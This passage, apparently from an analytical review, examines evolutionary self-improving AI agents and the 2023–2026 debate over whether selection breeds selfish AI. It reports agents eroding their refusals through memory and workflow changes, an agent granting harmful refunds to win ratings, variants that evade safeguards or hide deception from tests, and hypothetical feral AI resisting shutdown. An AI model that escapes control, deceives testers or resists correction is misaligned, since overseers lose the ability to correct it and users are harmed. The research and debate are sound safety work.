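In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that proposes improvements is fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step part of the code that agents can rewrite. They tested this on tasks outside programming, including predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper. Accuracy rose from zero to 71%, but the starting score is misleadingly low because the first agent's answers were in the wrong format.

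Agents also passed on better ways of improving. The researchers ran improvement code from earlier runs for 50 rounds on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents this produced typically scored 0.63, while the original improvement code typically achieved nothing.

Some agents, without being told to, built a file for storing notes that later generations could read. When accuracy at predicting paper decisions fell to 52% in generation 66, an agent recorded that the previous changes had overcorrected and set a target of 62 to 64%. Each agent's run still had a time limit, but its plans could remain in the file after the run ended.

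In the main experiments, agents could not change the rule for choosing parents. In a smaller experiment, the search began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite that rule. The table shows average performance on two kinds of task.

| Rule for choosing parents | Final score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then rewritten by agents | 0.491 |
| Written by the researchers, favouring high scores and few children | 0.532 |

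The starting agent scored 0.030, so random choice produced about four-fifths of the gain that the researchers' rule did. The differences between the three rules were not statistically significant. These results fit the earlier finding that simple search methods can do well without favouring high-scoring parents, and they make it less certain how much selection contributes than He's simulation might suggest.

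In all five runs of the middle version, agents adopted rules that combined scores with a bonus for having few children. If *N* is the total number of children in the archive and *n* is the number an agent has, the bonus is proportional to

√(ln(*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1)).

With 50 children in total, this bonus is about 1.98 for a childless agent and 0.89 for one with four. The newest agent applies the rule and has no children yet, so the bonus favours it. But the researchers' own rule also favours childless agents, and this kind of bonus is a standard way to explore new options. The result shows a way that an agent's conduct outside the test could affect whether it has children, but it is not evidence that agents were trying to get themselves copied.

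*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search that evolves the evaluators as well as the agents, so the standard of success changes during the search. A new evaluator can take over only after passing a check against ground truth that does not depend on the evaluators, so the agents cannot freely set the standard.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the benchmark from the loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In their system, ELITE, a language model proposes several improvements and makes each one in a separate copy of the parent. It then reads the modified copies' code and builds one child from the changes that work well together. Automatic checks confirm that the child runs and can use its tools, but not that it is better at programming.

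ELITE's final agent scored 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, up from 60.0% for the starting agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, each less than two tasks ahead. But ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its performance collapsed without the automatic checks.

ELITE's result weakens the assumption that a human benchmark must determine which changes survive. In ELITE, the language model's judgement of the code determines what the next agent inherits. If the model tended to select code with broader permissions or larger memory reserves, those traits could spread over generations without raising a score. Ren and colleagues do not report such a tendency.

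The table compares the six systems.

| System | What the next agent inherits | What decides who becomes a parent | Whether agents can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent's scaffold, with an edit | Score and number of working children | No |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | Results of an agent's descendants | No |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The same, with edits that can draw on other lineages | A fixed policy in the outer loop | No |
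| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including its improvement code and notes | Score and number of working children | Only in the smaller experiment |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The parent's scaffold, with an edit | Results from evaluators that also evolve | Partly, because the search can replace evaluators |
| ELITE | Compatible changes from several versions | The current agent is the only parent | There is no contest between parents |

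### Misevolution by four routes

Researchers also use "self-evolving" more broadly, for a single agent that changes through experience without competing against rivals. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied whether such changes make agents less safe. They looked for harmful, unintended changes, which they call "misevolution", in four parts of an agent: its language model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

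| Route | What changed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained on tasks they had generated themselves | Every model tested became less safe |
| Memory | A coding agent stored lessons from three rounds of SWE-bench | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote tools and reused them on later tasks | The later task was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average |
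| Workflow | A search improved an agent's workflow over 20 rounds | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The workflow experiment is the closest to evolutionary search, because a program repeatedly changed the workflow and measured its performance on coding tasks. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them or chose among them. Given a harmful request, this seemingly harmless workflow tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

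The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents also made several attempts at a task and chose among them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues looked for harmful changes to the agents' code, but did not report whether the agents became less likely to refuse harmful requests. A change that looks harmless in the code can still make an agent less likely to refuse.

Memory could also change an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. In a separate set of 40 cases, several leading models chose actions that harmed users or the business more than 60% of the time when given records of past actions and ratings, but none did so without the records.

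Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. For the workflow, a safety instruction in the selection step raised the rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Warnings worked better when agents were deciding whether to turn outside software into a tool, with one model's refusal rate for projects with hidden malicious code rising from 7.28% to 69.0%.

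The memory and workflow results are fairly strong evidence that improving an agent on one measure can damage a property nobody is measuring. The harmful choices based on past ratings appeared in several models, but each of the two drops in refusals was found in a single system and model. The tool results show that agents often create unsafe tools, but not that the agents became less safe, because there is no comparison from before they evolved. None of the experiments tested whether agents gathered resources, copies or control beyond what their tasks needed.

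### Agents under selection by human benchmarks

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidates are agents, and they meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution: they vary, some leave more offspring than others, and their abilities are heritable. In He's analysis, if one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average. A defender of the evolutionary argument can't dismiss these systems by saying that the loop selects only programs, because the selected code directs an agent that acts, observes the results and can help to create its successor.

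The same evidence can also be read as reassuring. People wrote the benchmarks, and the agent's work ends with the test or the time limit. An agent that took spare memory or copied itself inside the sandbox would not have more offspring unless this raised its score or helped it write a better child. Even the notes that the hyperagents left for later generations were about doing better on the researchers' tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents cost more to run than the original, but using more computing power to solve a task is not in itself an attempt to acquire resources.

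This reassurance depends on how people build the loop. In the smaller hyperagents experiment, the newest agent influenced which agents were chosen as parents, and ELITE improved its agent without a benchmark deciding what survived. Neither system gave agents lasting control of their own copying. Developers also have little reason to let agents choose the parents yet, because the agents' rules did no better than the researchers' own.

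## The dispute over bred and wild AI, 2023 to 2026

Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that AI systems would have no drive for power because natural selection had not shaped them. Systems such as PromptBreeder and the Darwin Gödel Machine do select among prompts and agents, but people choose the selection tests. Since 2023, AI researchers, philosophers and biologists have argued over whether selection under human control can produce selfish systems and how long that control will last.

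### Hendrycks on competition between developers

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection will act on AI and favour selfish systems. He was thinking mainly of selection in the market rather than inside a search loop. In this market, companies and armies adopt some AI agents and drop others, and developers imitate the ones that succeed.

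This process meets Lewontin's conditions. Agents differ, some spread more widely than others, and new agents resemble old ones. The resemblance doesn't require copying, because developers can train a model from scratch and still pass on features of its predecessor by reusing the design and the training data.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the equation is

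change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*,

where *z* is the trait and *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Nothing in the equation refers to genes or to living things.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI agents are hard to switch off. If businesses keep these agents in use for longer, each might leave an average of 1.5 copies while an ordinary agent leaves one. The next generation has 30 such agents among 110, so their share rises from 20% to 27%. If developers instead withdraw agents that are hard to switch off, each might leave an average of only half a copy. The next generation has 10 among 90, so their share falls to 11%. The equation holds in both cases. Much of the later dispute is about which case is more realistic.

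Hendrycks gives several reasons to expect the first. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better for its owner. An agent built into a business's daily operations is harder to replace than one the business can easily turn off. An agent with more influence and resources can achieve more for whoever uses it. Businesses also save money by checking their agents' work less, and a business that refuses to let agents make decisions may lose to rivals that let them.

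He also argues from history that developers have repeatedly accepted less insight into their systems in return for better performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. This history supports his claim that competition can outweigh safety, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, because a program can be hard to understand without gaining anything at people's expense.

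Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. His examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves people without jobs. By that standard, a mechanical loom that put weavers out of work was also selfish. The broad definition makes his conclusion easier to defend but less alarming.

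In an appendix, Hendrycks separates selfishness from power-seeking. An agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that uses them to create other agents, and an extreme pursuit of power can reduce an agent's fitness when it has competitors. So even on his account, selection favours a disposition to acquire things only where doing so helps a system spread.

In the appendix, Hendrycks also responds to the objection that people, not nature, select AI systems. He argues that competition largely dictates what people select, so a developer who chooses the best-selling agent is acting on behalf of the market. If a developer chooses a safer but less useful agent, a rival's agent may spread instead. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

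### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

That distinction is central to *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but consider them a minimal test that dog breeding also meets. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the survivors.

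They use the "Darwinian space" from philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* to show how evolving populations differ. Each dimension of this imaginary space measures one feature of a population, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves or how far their success depends on their own characteristics instead of luck. Textbook cases of natural selection sit close together in one region. Marginal cases lie further away, such as empires, which can grow at different rates without having clear offspring.

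Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the textbook cases:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Copying errors and recombination | Possibly errors, but also deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes very large, including new designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from unrelated systems, as when companies borrow rivals' ideas |
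| Selection | Blind | Largely by people who can foresee some of the results |

Evolutionary search with language models fits the right-hand column well. GEPA bases its changes on a record of what went wrong, and most of CodeEvolve's edits replaced more than half of a program.

A population far from the textbook cases can still be unsafe, because large, deliberate changes can introduce a harmful trait faster than small random ones. Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important, and their case for optimism depends almost entirely on it.

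One side of the dispute describes AI as domesticated. Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction, so many regard house cats, most of which choose their own mates, as only partly domesticated. By this definition AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, and people decide when to start and stop even an evolutionary search. Developers are also likely to reject systems that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

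The claim is that domesticated systems will have the traits their breeders want, not that they will be safe. Few breeders want an AI that seeks power for itself, but breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI for killing.

Boudry and Friederich answer the argument from competition with examples of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and passengers' concern for safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but they do not show that AI will become safer too. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but a business may never notice that its AI agent has kept access the agent no longer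 needs. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to the claim that selection creates selfish schemers from nothing. But concealment can evolve without any intent to deceive, as it did when Ofria tried to remove fast copiers from Avida. The organisms had copied themselves from the start, as Boudry and Friederich's argument would require, but Ofria still ended up with the trait he was deliberately selecting against.

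The experiment also gives some support to Boudry and Friederich, who say that this kind of deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Ofria noticed the problem and eventually solved it.

Boudry and Friederich's optimism is conditional. They argue that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own. They agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would then favour systems that dominate others and resist being switched off. *Getting Back to Nature*, a biological review of such escapes, supports part of the analogy. It notes that domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, but that some have established themselves there anyway.

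An AI might also escape human control and direct its own evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that this would not be blind selection either, because the AI would choose its improvements with foresight. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likewise separates "agent-directed" evolution, in which agents control where the search effort goes, from Darwinian selection. But domestication is reassuring because people choose the systems that suit them, not because the selection involves foresight. An AI that chose its own successors would apply whatever preferences it had.

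### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that domestication is less stable than the philosophers suppose. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the origin of multicellular life. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines their subject, "evolvable AI", as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve.

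They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and whatever helps them spread becomes more common. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that the paper lists PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt as breeding, and cites AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine as steps towards more open-ended evolution. Tierra is their main example of a digital ecosystem because its parasites evolved without anyone scoring them.

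Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but they worry that it may not last because of what AI developers breed for. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of their milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system to deceive people or avoid their control. A figure from the paper, included in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, shows that breeders stay in charge when the trait they select for has no connection with controllability, whereas every improvement in cognitive ability may weaken developers' control a little.

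The argument does not require AI to become more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. The argument does not require hostility either. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the Earth uninhabitable for the organisms already living there.

A second argument is that several parties may select a model's traits. Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and modify them. The developer may select for docility, but that docility can disappear if a social media platform then selects for whatever keeps people online, or a criminal for whatever evades filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the paper's conclusion that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

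The third argument is that once systems reproduce on their own, any attempt to stop them will select for those that can evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

The arithmetic only partly supports them. Suppose that every feral agent turns into ten copies per round and that safeguards then delete 95% of the copies. The population halves each round, so 10,000 agents shrink to about ten after ten rounds. Now suppose that one of the original agents is a variant that hides better, and the safeguards delete only 80% of its copies. Its descendants double in number each round and reach about 1,000 after ten rounds, so almost all the surviving agents are better hiders.

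Imperfect control could prevent this. If each agent becomes *b* copies per round, its line dies out when the safeguards delete more than 1 − 1/*b* of them. The safeguards would therefore have to delete more than 90% of every variant, including ones that have yet to appear, if each agent became ten copies, and more than 99.9% if it became 1,000. Because software can copy itself very quickly, the requirement may in practice come close to the complete control that the paper calls for.

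The paper's boldest suggestion is that evolvable AI may become a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) praises the biological analysis but does not consider this established, because the trends the paper cites, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution. The paper acknowledges that AI systems still depend on people for maintenance.

### Boudry on many breeders and chess programs

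Boudry responded in May 2026 with the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and then with a commentary for the journal that had published the paper. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought it was much further away than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggested.

Boudry argued that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, and often without a conscious plan. Different breeders also want different things, which should make it less likely that all AI systems end up with the same selfish character. He compared a criminal who breeds AI for fraud to a tobacco company that makes its cigarettes more addictive, because in both cases the harm comes from people's intentions.

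This is a good reply to the claim that many selectors amount to an ecosystem, but it is less reassuring, because breeders with different goals may still share a preference. A bank, a hospital and a fraudster all want agents that finish their tasks. If keeping spare computing power made agents a little more reliable, all three might select for it without meaning to.

Boudry answered the argument about cognitive ability with the example of chess programs, which people have selected for strength for decades. The programs now easily beat the best human players and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire to dominate does not come with ability and arises only if someone programs it in or blind selection produces it over thousands of generations.

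The chess example refutes the idea that greater ability always weakens control. But a chess program only chooses moves, so extra strength gives it no new way to affect anything outside the game. An agent that can write software and use a company's accounts could gain new ways to do so as it becomes more capable. Boudry and Friederich made a similar point in their paper. They described a chess program's goal as narrow and said that such programs have no conception of themselves or of how they affect the world. They added that AI companies will have strong incentives to build systems that have both.

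Boudry also disputed that the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to an ecosystem, because people designed the benchmarks that determine which agents reproduce, and none of the agents reproduces in the wild. He quoted a comparison by the chatbot Claude, which had likened the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics. He is right about the original Darwin Gödel Machine. His description fits some later systems less well, including ELITE, which doesn't use a benchmark to decide what the next agent inherits.

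He argued that language models write deceptive text because they learned from human writing, in which people deceive each other. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to leave more offspring than honest ones over many generations. At present the opposite happens, because AI companies retrain models that deceive people. However, companies can only retrain a model for deception they detect, and selection would favour the deception they miss.

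Finally, Boudry doubted that even feral AI would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have fought for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He expected well-behaved AI systems to hunt down feral ones. In a footnote, he mentioned one exception, that humans drove several species of large animal to extinction, but he thought the comparison failed because those animals were no match for human intelligence, while feral AI would face other AI.

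### Rare failures and the limits of testing

Müller and colleagues published their reply on 2 July 2026. They argue mainly that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control, because people can test only what an AI system does. They call such testing "phenotypic", after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. As systems become more complex, tests become less likely to reveal a rare but catastrophic failure.

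Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks. The chance that it passes 1,000 tests without a failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. If people use it for a million tasks, they can expect about 100 disasters. Search loops run far fewer tests than this. PromptBreeder scored a unit on 100 questions at a time, and the Darwin Gödel Machine first tried a new agent on only ten tasks.

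They also say that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse, and that deception could give AI systems leverage over people. They cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They do not regard this copying as a product of evolution, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Given the stakes, they invoke the precautionary principle, which the United Nations adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration and which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

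Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that breeders of AI will see only its behaviour, but points out that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already noted that this ignorance could do harm, since crop breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident.

The comparison shows that people can breed successfully without understanding what they breed, but it does not fully answer the argument about rare failures. Testing a potato doesn't change whether it is poisonous, so a breeder who tastes enough potatoes will discover the poison, but an AI agent may behave differently in a test, as Avida's organisms did. People can also install the same agent in thousands of businesses at once, so a single undetected flaw reaches much further than one bad crop.

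Boudry's broader answer is that a program's "goal" is a narrow target that applies only during a task, unlike an animal's drives, which serve its survival and stay with it in every situation. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". This describes ordinary training well, but it fits the Darwin Gödel Machine less well because that system keeps or drops a whole agent's code. Even there, the agent's survival depends on coding tasks.

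He also rejects the appeal to precaution, because forgoing a technology carries risks too. His example is nuclear power, where excessive caution prolonged the use of fossil fuels and led to many deaths from air pollution. He concedes that precaution may make sense for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and Müller and colleagues see evolvable AI as such a risk.

### Common ground and the remaining disagreement

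By the summer of 2026 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that evolution can happen in software, and that its results depend on what the environment rewards and who controls reproduction. They regard evolving prompts and programs for human benchmarks as breeding, and think that AI reproducing freely in the wild would tend to become selfish. Boudry also endorses the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

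Hendrycks believes that competition already makes human selection behave much like natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not go that far, but they expect breeding for ability to undermine the breeders' control. Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep selecting for obedience and to remain able to recognise it. The disagreement is largely empirical, and would narrow if researchers bred agents for ability over many generations and measured, with tests that played no part in the selection, whether the agents became harder to correct or switch off. None of them cites such an experiment.

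### Rana and Singh's thresholds

The distinction between breeding and ecosystems is also hard to apply in law. Rana and Singh, writing in the same journal on 10 July 2026, argued that regulators need a way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to require special controls. Existing rules mostly ask what a model can do and what its developer intends it for. They propose an additional "evolvability risk assessment", which would examine the whole system around the model for five properties:

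- It can copy itself or start new instances without human involvement.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting itself or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its environment, for example through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

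The table applies these properties to three systems from earlier sections.

| System | Copies itself | Passes on changes | Produces variation | Faces selection | Can act on its environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for survival and copying | Only inside a simulated computer |
| PromptBreeder | No, the loop does it | Yes | Yes | Yes, by test scores | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly, since agents write their successors' code when the loop tells them to | Yes | Yes | Yes, by benchmarks | Yes, but only in a sandbox |

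All three systems have the middle properties, so those properties show that a system evolves but not whether it is dangerous. The first and last properties better distinguish breeding from a potential ecosystem. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that could rent its own servers and decide when to make successors would fully have all five properties.

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's prompts, memories, tools and model components came from. These lineage records could help investigators find every descendant of a faulty agent. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require sandboxes, independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Each version would also need a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

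Most of these are prohibitions or requirements, not measurements. Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or persistence is too much, or how regulators should weigh the five properties against each other. A system could also pass their shutdown tests and still fail on a rare occasion, which is the weakness Müller and colleagues describe. The rules against self-deployment avoid some of that difficulty, because an inspector can check whether an agent has permission to rent a server without predicting what the agent would do with it.

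## Whether selecting programs keeps acquisitive dispositions out

A defender of the evolutionary argument can accept that AI developers now breed prompts and programs, and still deny that breeding them could produce a drive for power. This defence has three premises:

1. Evolutionary search with language models produces prompts and programs.
2. Prompts and programs have no persistent goals.
3. Selection cannot favour an acquisitive disposition in something that has no persistent goals.

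If all three are true, selection in these loops cannot favour systems that acquire resources, copies or control beyond what their task requires. Even if one is false, the conclusion may still hold for another reason, such as what the evaluator rewards.

### What the loop produces

The archives of PromptBreeder, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve contain prompts or programs, as the defence assumes, but these do nothing until something runs them. PromptBreeder describes a prompt as the program of a language model, so changing the prompt changes the program. A loop that keeps one prompt and drops another therefore selects between two ways for a model to behave.

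The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also contains only text, but that text is the scaffold of an agent that runs commands and edits files. The fact that the loop copies prompts and programs does not settle whether the system that runs them has goals.

### Bounded tasks and Drexler's services

Many evolved programs clearly have no persistent goals. FunSearch's functions, PromptBreeder's prompts and AlphaEvolve's search programs all do short, limited jobs, and none of these systems is designed to reward holding memory or making copies.

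Drexler, the AI researcher whom Boudry quotes, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people wrongly picture advanced AI as a mind that exists continuously and pursues aims in the world. He preferred to describe AI systems as services that perform tasks, such as translating text or steering a car. The table gives part of his comparison between organisms and engineered systems, and the last column applies it to programs evolved by AlphaEvolve.

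| Feature | Organisms | Engineered AI | AlphaEvolve's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development | Evolution, within a research project |
| Source of new instances | Birth and development | Downloading files | Copying files |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Fitness for purpose | The user's scores |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional | Unnecessary |
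| Acting on the world | Necessary | Optional | Unnecessary |

AlphaEvolve's programs resemble organisms only in the first row of the table. Drexler's argument depends more on the last two rows, because he accepts that instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it more intelligent would not widen that goal. Gathering computers would waste effort, which developers can select against.

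Drexler adds that strong optimisation can make a system safer by removing abilities its task does not need, in the way that designing a car for racing removes room for passengers. But this works only if the task has limits and the score penalises resource use and side effects. Most search loops cap resource use but don't penalise it below the cap.

The difference matters in the earlier arithmetic example, where candidate D got 78 answers right and candidate E got 81. Suppose D uses one unit of computing and E uses five.

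| Rule | D's score | E's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No candidate may use more than ten units | 78 | 81 | E |
| Each unit after the first costs one point | 78 | 77 | D |

Under the first rule, a program that used ten units to get 82 answers right would beat both. The limit prevents very large uses of computing but does not discourage smaller ones. Some searches do penalize programs for using one resource, as the encryption work by Gorantala and colleagues does for time.

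Drexler accepts that some AI systems may not be bounded services. He gives the example of a system with internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, and which might bet that prices will fall and then crash a power grid. He also notes that evolutionary pressure produced powerful agents from our ancestors' simpler minds, so the unintended emergence of dangerous agent behaviour in AI is a real concern. His argument is a good reason to build bounded services, but it does not show that an evolutionary search will always produce them.

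### Optimised programs and optimisers

A loop can select a program because it achieves a result, even if the program does not pursue that result. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a design that would do so, though the cap does no searching. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system.

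A search process can also produce an optimiser, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a "mesa-optimiser". The paper's main analogy is biological evolution. Plants mostly follow rules that evolution fixed in advance, whereas humans make their own plans. Humans also pursue food, resources and company instead of trying directly to spread their genes, so an evolved optimiser's goals can differ from the standard used to select it.

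Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a search would favour an optimiser. Suppose a system must handle *N* situations, each of which needs a different response. The search has a budget *P*, measured by how many times it can halve the range of options. It can spend the whole budget on fixed rules, which gives each situation *P*/*N*. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of the budget on building a program that does *x* units of searching by itself in any situation it meets. Each situation then gets

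(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

The table uses invented numbers. The budget is 100, and a program that does 10 units of its own searching costs 60 to build.

| Situations | Fixed rules only | With a search inside the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 30 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 12 |

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, a program that searches does better than fixed rules only when it must handle many situations. They acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions, and they support their case with theory rather than experiments. The model supports Drexler's advice to keep tasks narrow, which they mention as a possible way to make unwanted optimisers less likely.

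They also note that a search that improves a program in small steps may never reach an optimiser, because part of a planning procedure may be useless until the rest is in place. Language models have since reduced this obstacle, because a model can write a complete planning procedure in one edit.

AlphaEvolve's evolved search programs fit the definition of an optimiser. A program that packs shapes into a box, for instance, tries many arrangements and compares them using a score in its own code. But Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with optimisers that appear when the task isn't optimisation, and here people ask for an optimiser. Novikov and colleagues suspect that functions that construct a solution directly work better when the solution is highly symmetric, and that search programs work better when it isn't.

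These programs can have internal targets that differ from the evaluator's score. In the matrix multiplication work, the evaluator counted multiplications, while the evolved program reduced an error and a penalty that AlphaEvolve had added. This difference is harmless because the program searches only through lists of numbers. None of those lists represents taking over another processor, so the program could not discover that doing so would help. It also has no goal that lasts beyond the run.

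A Darwin Gödel Machine agent has a wider range of options because it chooses among commands, some of which can start new processes or use more memory. Its work still ends with the task, but goals can last longer if an agent stores information for its successors. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that saving information would make optimisers more likely, though they treated a network that saves it from one episode to the next as hypothetical. Some hyperagents have stored information in a simple form, by leaving notes for later generations.

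A search can favour an acquisitive goal even when acquisition is not part of the score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a search that selects robots for cleaning floors. A robot that aims to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner will score well if the floor is the easiest source of dust. Later, it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. The search would have selected a robot that gathers more than its task needs, because gathering dust also cleaned the floor during the tests.

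This example is hypothetical, so it shows that such selection is possible but not how often it happens. It applies to systems that can represent a goal and choose actions to achieve it, which FunSearch's functions cannot do. The claim that evolved programs have no persistent goals is therefore well supported for short functions but much less so for agents.

### Survival as the score in Core War

FunSearch's functions could be harmless because they have no persistent goals, or because they gain nothing by surviving or taking resources. An experiment that evolved similar short programs but rewarded them for surviving would better distinguish these explanations.

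Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Digital Red Queen*, although their aim was to study evolutionary arms races. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. They can overwrite one another's code, and a warrior is eliminated when an opponent has stopped all of that warrior's processes.

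A warrior starts with one thread, which is a point in memory where the computer is running its code. It can run up to 8,000 at once. Each warrior's code has at most 100 instructions, and a battle lasts up to 80,000 steps.

The score depends only on survival. In a battle between *N* warriors, the evaluator spreads *N* points evenly over the 80,000 steps. At each step, the surviving warriors share the points for that step equally. Suppose that one of two warriors dies after 20,000 steps:

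| Part of the battle | Points available | Survivor | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20,000 steps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last 60,000 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

If both had lasted to the end, each would have scored 1. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

The mutation operator was GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model given instructions that explained the game. In each round, the loop evolved a new warrior to fight the winners of earlier rounds, then added the new winner to the list of opponents. It used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each of many cells, here defined by how many threads a warrior started and how much of the memory it used.

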